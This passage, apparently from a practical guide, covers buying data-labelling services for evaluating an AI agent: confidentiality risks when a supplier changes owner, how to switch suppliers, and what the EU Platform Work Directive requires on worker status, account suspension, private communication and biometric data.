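Google had reason to worry, because a labelling company sees which tasks a customer's model fails at and what the customer plans to improve. The company may promise to keep this from its new shareholder, but the customer can't easily check. A retailer would have the same concern if a rival bought a stake in the firm reading its support transcripts. A contract can require the labelling company to give notice of a change of ownership and allow the customer to leave without a penalty.

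Switching suppliers is easier if the buyer owns the rubric, the gold items and every individual label, with a code for each reviewer. Otherwise it has to rebuild them, and its monthly failure-rate figures are interrupted while it does. Even with all the records, a new team may be stricter or more lenient than the old one, which would look like a change in the agent. Having both suppliers label the same 100 transcripts, with staff auditing them too, would cost an extra $1,500 and give a rough idea of the difference. This works only while the old supplier is still operating, and Mechanical Turk's users had about a month's notice.

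### The EU Platform Work Directive

EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. It covers platforms that use automated monitoring or decision-making to organise people's work, including online work such as labelling. It applies to work done in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere. It probably doesn't cover a supplier whose employees work under human managers without such systems. The main duties fall on the platform, but they affect what a buyer can ask for and what it may cost.

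If the facts indicate that a platform controls someone's work, the law will presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Strict target times and close monitoring could count as signs of control. If reviewers gain employees' rights to a minimum wage and paid holiday, the supplier's costs will rise, so a buyer signing a long contract should agree in advance who will pay the increase.

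The directive also requires a person, not software, to decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account, so a contract can't have the system automatically drop every reviewer who scores below 15 out of 20 on gold items. A buyer loses little from this, since such a rule would often remove reviewers who were just unlucky. Platforms must also give workers a way to communicate privately with one another, which the Mercor workers lost when their direct messages disappeared.

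Platforms may no longer process workers' private conversations, identify a worker by searching a database of faces, or collect workers' personal data when they aren't working or offering to work. If the GDPR allows it, platforms can still compare a worker's face with a picture the worker provided earlier, so the directive allows checks for borrowed accounts. The exact rules depend on the national law where the reviewer works, and a buyer with reviewers in several countries will need the supplier to explain which ones apply.
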